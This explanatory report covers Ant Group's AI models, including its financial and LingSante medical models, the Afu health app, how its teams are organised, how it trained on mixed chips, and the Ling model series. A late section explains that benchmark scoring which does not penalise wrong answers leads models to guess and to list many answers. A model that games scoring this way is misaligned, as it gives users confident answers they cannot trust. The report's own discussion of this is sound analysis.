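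The 2023 assistants mostly answered questions and drafted text, but Ant Group designed the new model to carry out a whole piece of research: find sources, reconcile conflicting figures from several reports, build a valuation in a spreadsheet and write up the result. It can handle about 256,000 tokens at once, enough for several long company reports.

Ant released a benchmark called FinFIRST alongside the model. It tests whether a model finds authoritative sources and gives accurate, complete and traceable answers, which is closer to an analyst's job than answering the single-choice questions in the public version of Fin-Eval. Ant also tested the model on six other benchmarks, including ones for spreadsheets and banking tasks. The model's page calls the results "competitive" with those of much larger general models but gives no scores.

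The page is more cautious than Ant's 2023 claims. It says the model needs further validation on long, complex tasks, and that professionals must review its valuations and investment conclusions.

### From the AI Healthcare Manager to Afu

Ant's consumer health service, which began public testing in September 2024 as the AI Healthcare Manager, grew quickly. Caixin Global's *Ant Group Elevates Health Care to Core Business in Major AI Push* (2025) also dates Ant's purchase of Haodf.com, an online consultation platform, to 2024, in a timeline that Caixin labels as AI-generated. In March 2025 Ant Group said that leading Chinese hospitals were adopting machines with its healthcare model built in, which they could run on their own premises. The claim that hospitals were adopting them comes from Ant, which sells the machines.

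The consumer service became a separate app, AQ, on 26 June 2025, according to Ant Group (2025). It offered more than 100 functions, such as explaining medical reports and recommending doctors. In December Ant gave it the Chinese name Ant A-Fu, usually written Afu.

Ant Group (2025) announced 100 million users a month after the app's launch, a total that seems to include everyone who had tried the service since testing began. In December, Ant Group reported 15 million monthly users and more than 5 million questions a day. *Ant Group Open-Sources LingSante, a 560B Medical AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that total users had reached 150 million by November 2026, with nearly 20 million consultations a day. The daily figure is a better sign of growth than the total, if Ant counts consultations and questions the same way.

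A medical ethics post on the BMJ blogs warns that privacy, diagnostic accuracy and algorithmic bias matter more with such rapid adoption. Ant says the app does not diagnose patients or replace doctors.

### LingSante

On 23 November 2026 Ant released the weights, or parameters, of two medical models in its new LingSante family. The larger one has 560 billion parameters, uses 25 billion per token, and can read up to a million tokens at once, according to *LingSante-3.1-flash*, a page from Ant's AI lab, inclusionAI. inclusionAI's *LingSante-3.1-air-VL* describes the smaller one, which has 124 billion parameters and also accepts images. An earlier medical model, Ling-3.0-flash-Santé, had appeared on 4 September, according to OpenRouter's *Ling 3.0 Flash Sante* (2026).

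All three carry the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them, including commercially. This is a large change from 2023, when Ant described its medical model in a paper that offered no download and tested its financial model only with partners.

The training method has expanded since 2023 but is still similar. Faisal lists medical text mixed into pretraining, then fine-tuning on examples, much like the first two stages in 2023. Ant then added reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing well on specific tasks, and distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of several "teacher" models.

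Its results are good but uneven. Le Fil IA's *Ant Group publie LingSante-3.1-flash, un modèle MoE à poids ouverts* (2026) gives these scores from the model's page:

| Test | LingSante-3.1-flash | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 65.72 | 64.18 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| MedQA-USMLE | 94.50 | 97.33 (not named) |
| InclusionMed-DxFiles | 56.09 | 73.40 (Gemini 4 Argon) |

Ant deserves some credit for publishing the last result, in which its model trails by 17 points. According to Faisal, the independent tester Artificial Analysis scored the model at 23.3% on long-context medical reasoning, but that number is hard to interpret without other models' scores.

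Faisal reports that, according to its page, the model is for research and evaluation only, is not a medical device, and must not be an independent basis for diagnosis or treatment. Yet Afu already uses it, according to Yicai's *蚂蚁百灵开源医疗健康模型 LingSante-3.1-flash* (2026). This use is consistent with those limits if Afu only gives general information and doctors make the decisions, but general information is hard to separate from diagnosis when a user points a camera at a rash, as Afu now invites users to do. When a reporter for Yicai Global's *Ant’s AI Health Management App to Offer Medical Suggestions via Videos* (2026) tried this with a skin problem, the app asked for more details and then made suggestions.

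Afu's main safeguard is that users can ask a human doctor to check an answer. This service covers 16 medical departments for text answers, according to Leiphone's *从“望闻问切”到开源模型，蚂蚁阿福加速打通AI健康服务闭环*. Gu Jinjie, who leads Ant's medical models, told reporters that more than half of the discrepancies the doctors found involved insufficient information. Ant has since used this feedback to train the model to ask more questions before it answers. Testing on PubMedQA could not have revealed the problem, because that benchmark always supplies the evidence.

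Yesil (2026) points out in *Ant Group Open-Sources Afu Medical Models* that hospitals that download the models also become responsible for safety, legal liability and clinical validation. The reference setup for the larger model needs eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. Chen Xiuyuan, a thoracic surgeon at Peking University People's Hospital, told Leiphone that many hospitals cannot run large models for thousands of simultaneous users. He also said that doctors have little time to read long answers, and that a tool could add to their work if they had to check its every suggestion.

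## Who built the models, and how was the work organised?

Ant had an AI department years before it had a language model. The 2019 TitAnt paper on fraud detection lists six authors, all from that department: Shaosheng Cao and Yuan Qi in Hangzhou, Jun Zhou and Xinxing Yang in Beijing, Xiaolong Li near Seattle, and Cen Chen in Singapore.

Jun Zhou probably went on to lead work on Bailing. ITBear's *蚂蚁集团周俊* (2026) reports a talk by Zhou Jun, an Ant vice-president, on how he and his team made very large language models cheaper to run. Zhou Jun is the same name in Chinese order, but the name is common and the article does not mention TitAnt, so he may be a different person.

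### One base model and several teams

Two vice-presidents led the main projects in 2023, Xu Peng on Bailing and Wang Xiaohang on the financial model. Other groups wrote the papers on the medical model and on CodeFuse, the coding model. Xu told the South China Morning Post that Ant would also use Bailing across its own operations.

With this layout, the company pays for pretraining, the most expensive step, only once. If the base model was trained on a trillion tokens, Ant's figure for its general text, the medical team's further training on 15.4 billion tokens would have cost about 1.5% as much. A team of medical specialists also did not need to know how to keep a thousand chips running.

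The teams depended on each other. When the base team releases a better model, each specialised team has to repeat its training and tests, because a correction learned for one set of parameters does not fit another. A flaw in the base model can spread to every product, and someone has to divide the chips among the teams. This arrangement was also incomplete in 2023, as the coding team had trained one model from scratch and built another on Meta's Code Llama.

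### NextEvo

In January 2024, news emerged that Ant had set up a unit called NextEvo, led by Xu Peng, to drive and coordinate its core AI work (Jiang, *Chinese fintech giant Ant Group sets up AI unit*). The unit was responsible for Bailing, AI algorithms and engineering, language processing and AI-generated content.

The account of NextEvo and its remit comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Chinese outlet 36Kr reported it first. Jiang wrote for the South China Morning Post, whose article discloses that Ant's affiliate Alibaba owns the paper. That ownership would matter more if the article were judging Ant's models rather than reporting an internal reorganisation. Part of the account also matches information that was already public, because Xu had been speaking for Bailing since the previous autumn.

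Jiang describes Xu as a former Google engineer. Sumability's short news digest, *Alibaba's Ant Group Launches NextEvo AI Unit to Drive Growth*, adds that he spent more than ten years there working on machine translation and advertising algorithms. The translation work would have been useful experience, because it also requires a model that produces text.

Ant's chief technology officer, He Zhengyu, was a more senior spokesman for the models. In a speech in Hong Kong in March 2024, he said that Ant tested all its AI products with its own security platform, Yitianjian, and put them through an ethics review (Vipin PG, 2024, *Breaking the AI Accessibility Barrier*). He also gave the company's statement when it released its first trillion-parameter Ling model in October 2025. The base model team presumably reports to him.

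### Who leads Bailing now?

By September 2026, someone known as Xiting headed both Bailing and Ant's basic intelligence technology department. 智东西's *蚂蚁百灵负责人：AGI不止Coding一条路* (2026) names three colleagues who joined him for a rare press briefing: Yueyin for the financial model, Jinjie for the health app Afu's technology, and Lingyao for the underlying language model. Jinjie is probably Gu Jinjie, who leads Ant's medical models.

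Xiting may be Zhou Jun. The name "Xiting" appears without a surname, and staff at Alibaba and its affiliates often use work nicknames. Xiting and Zhou also each described the same kind of design, a mix of two forms of attention, as their own team's work. This is only an inference, since a department head and a vice-president could easily describe the same project.

It is unclear whether NextEvo still exists. Jiemian News's report on the same briefing mentioned neither the unit nor Xu Peng. Xiting's department now does what was NextEvo's most important job, so Ant has probably renamed the unit or absorbed it.

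Ant has a second group building language models. Lan Zhenzhong directs an artificial general intelligence centre in Ant's research institute, according to 智东西's *数亿元！蚂蚁AGI研究中心主任大模型创业，拿下新融资* (2026). His team makes the LLaDA models, which use diffusion. The model starts from noise and refines many tokens in parallel over several rounds, instead of writing one token after another. The team released LLaDA 2.2, with roughly 100 billion parameters, in July 2026. Lan also teaches at Westlake University and founded a start-up, partly owned by Ant, that works on the same technology.

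### Training without premium chips

In March 2025, the Bailing team published *Every FLOP Counts*, its first detailed account of training a very large model. The paper, credited to the "Ling Team", describes two mixture-of-experts models. The larger one, Ling-Plus, has 290 billion parameters and uses 28.8 billion of them for each token. Ant trained it on 9 trillion tokens using five hardware configurations, because the best chips were scarce and Ant's commercial services needed them too.

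The paper does not name the chips, but it lists their peak speeds and hourly costs. The last column below is calculated from those figures.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Yuan per hour | Yuan per 10¹⁸ operations at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 7.00 | 5.3 |
| B | 120 | 4.50 | 10.4 |
| C | 312 | 10.00 | 8.9 |
| D | 989 | 27.50 | 7.7 |
| E | 147 | 5.64 | 10.7 |

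Three of the four alternatives to D, the premium chip, cost less per hour but more for the same amount of calculation. The fourth, A, costs about a third less than D for the same calculation and was also the easiest to obtain. Ant's result therefore seems to depend heavily on A, and it does not show that weaker chips are cheaper in general.

The team estimated that training on a trillion tokens would cost 6.35 million yuan on D and 5.08 million on lower-specification hardware, a saving of 20%. The first figure also gives a rough idea of how efficiently the chips worked:

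operations needed: 6 × 28.8 × 10⁹ × 10¹² ≈ 1.7 × 10²³

cost on D at peak speed: 1.7 × 10²³ / 10¹⁸ × 7.7 ≈ 1.3 million yuan

The estimate is almost five times as high, which implies the chips would run at about 21% of their peak. Ant had reported 40% in 2023, but a mixture-of-experts model spends more time moving data because its experts sit on different chips.

The saving over 9 trillion tokens would be about 11 million yuan, less than 0.1% of Ant's reported annual research budget of 20.5 billion yuan. Ant probably gained much more from being able to train the model at all when premium chips were hard to get.

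Because Ant mixed fast and slow chips, it used a method called EDiT to keep the fast ones from waiting for the slow ones. Groups of chips work separately and combine their results after a set time, so the faster ones can do more steps in between. The paper reports a gain of up to 66.1%, but describes it in one place as a cut in training time and in another as a speed-up, which would cut the time by only about 40%. The team also found that tiny differences in how chips round numbers could build up into noticeably different models.

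In its own tests, Ant found Ling-Plus comparable to other open models of similar size and particularly good at using software tools. Ant released the model openly, so anyone could check these results.

### From Ling-1T to Ling-3.2

Ant publishes its open models under the name inclusionAI, which describes itself as a home for Ant's open-source projects in artificial general intelligence, including models and training systems. It therefore seems to be more a shared label for several teams' work than a single department.

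When Ant Group released Ling-1T in October 2025, it divided the model family into three series. Ling models answer directly, Ring models reason at length before answering, and Ming models handle images, sound and video as well as text. Ling-2.5-1T and Ring-2.5-1T followed in February 2026. Ant Group reported that Ling-2.5-1T used about 5,890 tokens per problem on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, compared with 15,000 to 23,000 for leading thinking models at the same accuracy. In April, a ModelScope post announced Ling-2.6.

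The main general models since 2025 are these:

| Date | Model | Total parameters | Used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Ling-Plus | 290 billion | 28.8 billion |
| October 2025 | Ling-1T | 1 trillion | – |
| February 2026 | Ling-2.5-1T | 1 trillion | – |
| August 2026 | Ling-3.0-flash | 124 billion | 5.1 billion |
| September 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash | 560 billion | 25 billion |
| November 2026 | Ling-3.2-flash | 560 billion | 25 billion |
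| November 2026 | Ling-3.2-air | 124 billion | 5.5 billion |

National Business Daily lists the open release of the Ling-3.0 base models on 20 August. The figures for that generation come from Leiphone, which also describes a much smaller version, Ling-3.0-tiny, with 7.9 billion parameters.

The team deliberately made its models smaller after February. Xiting told 智东西 that after releasing a trillion-parameter model in autumn 2025, the team decided that the model used too many chips for Chinese conditions, and tried to fit the same ability into a smaller one. However, Ling-3.1-flash uses about five times as many parameters per token as Ling-3.0-flash, and Xiting said that Ant was still exploring very large models.

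Part of the saving came from changing the model's attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons, or about 33 billion for 256,000 tokens. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it once per token, which takes much less computation but can lose details. Zhou Jun described a mix of seven parts linear attention to one part of a more conventional kind.

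The computation required for ordinary attention grows with the square of the text's length, as does that for the conventional part of the mixture. ITBear's report that this changed the growth for long texts from exponential to linear is therefore not quite right on either term. If the "parts" are layers, one layer in eight still makes all the comparisons. That removes seven-eighths of the comparisons, a large saving, but doubling the text's length still quadruples the number that remain.

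Ling-3.1-flash appeared at the end of September as a free trial, with an open release planned for later, according to TechNode's *Ant Group launches Ling-3.1-flash with 560 billion parameters* (2026). The version released on 5 November can also take in images and video, according to TechNode's *Ant launches Ling-3.2-flash multimodal model with million-token context* (2026), so it overlaps with Ming's original purpose.

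Ling-3.2-air followed on 24 November under the MIT licence. TechNode's *Ant releases Ling-3.2-air multimodal model under MIT license* (2026) gives Ant's result of 61% on AutomationBench-AA, a test of completing tasks with software. Ling-3.0-flash-VL, released in September, had scored 15.7%. The gain is very large for two and a half months, though it may partly reflect training aimed at that kind of task.

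### How the teams influence each other

The specialised models still follow the 2023 layout. Ant made its 2026 financial model from Ling-3.0-flash, and its larger LingSante medical model has the same dimensions as Ling-3.1-flash. But specialist knowledge now also goes into the general models. Yueyin said that financial experts with ten or twenty years' experience helped prepare data for pretraining as well as for the later stages. Ant had tried samples from overseas data suppliers and found two out of three wrong.

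The specialists also want the base model to admit when it does not know something. Lingyao explained that most benchmarks discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or no answer earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model trained to score well learns to guess. Yueyin gave the example of models that listed 85 possible answers on a finance benchmark, when a real analyst would accept two or three.

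The remedy is to penalise wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs c points, guessing is worthwhile only when the chance p of being right satisfies

p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of three points for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Yueyin said Ant's training puts extra weight on declining to answer in serious settings, but Lingyao pointed out that a model that declines more often may also give fewer right answers.

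Afu's team is instead concerned about the cost of running models for so many users. Jinjie said a consumer may leave after waiting five seconds, and that small models now answer some questions well enough to replace the largest one. Xiting gave this close fit between models and products as a reason for Ant to have its own base model. He told Jiemian News that many of Ant's products could not easily be built on another company's model.

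### The business units

On 7 November 2025, chief executive Han Xinyi created a Health Business Group through an internal memo, placing it at the same level as Alipay, digital payments, credit, and asset management and insurance, according to Caixin Global. Its president, Zhang Junjie, joined Ant in 2014 as one of the earliest members of Alipay's medical team and reports directly to Han. This gives Afu a powerful advocate when teams compete for chips or the base team's attention.

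Another unit, Ant Digital, sells AI to companies. According to Leiphone, its chief executive, Zhao Wenbiao, said in September 2026 that revenue from these sales was more than doubling each year. Ant Digital's main product, Agentar, offers about 200 ready-made AI agents for particular jobs, and tools to test them and control what they may do. MYbank's Bailing 2.0, an assistant for small-business owners, is a banking product and not a version of the Ling model.
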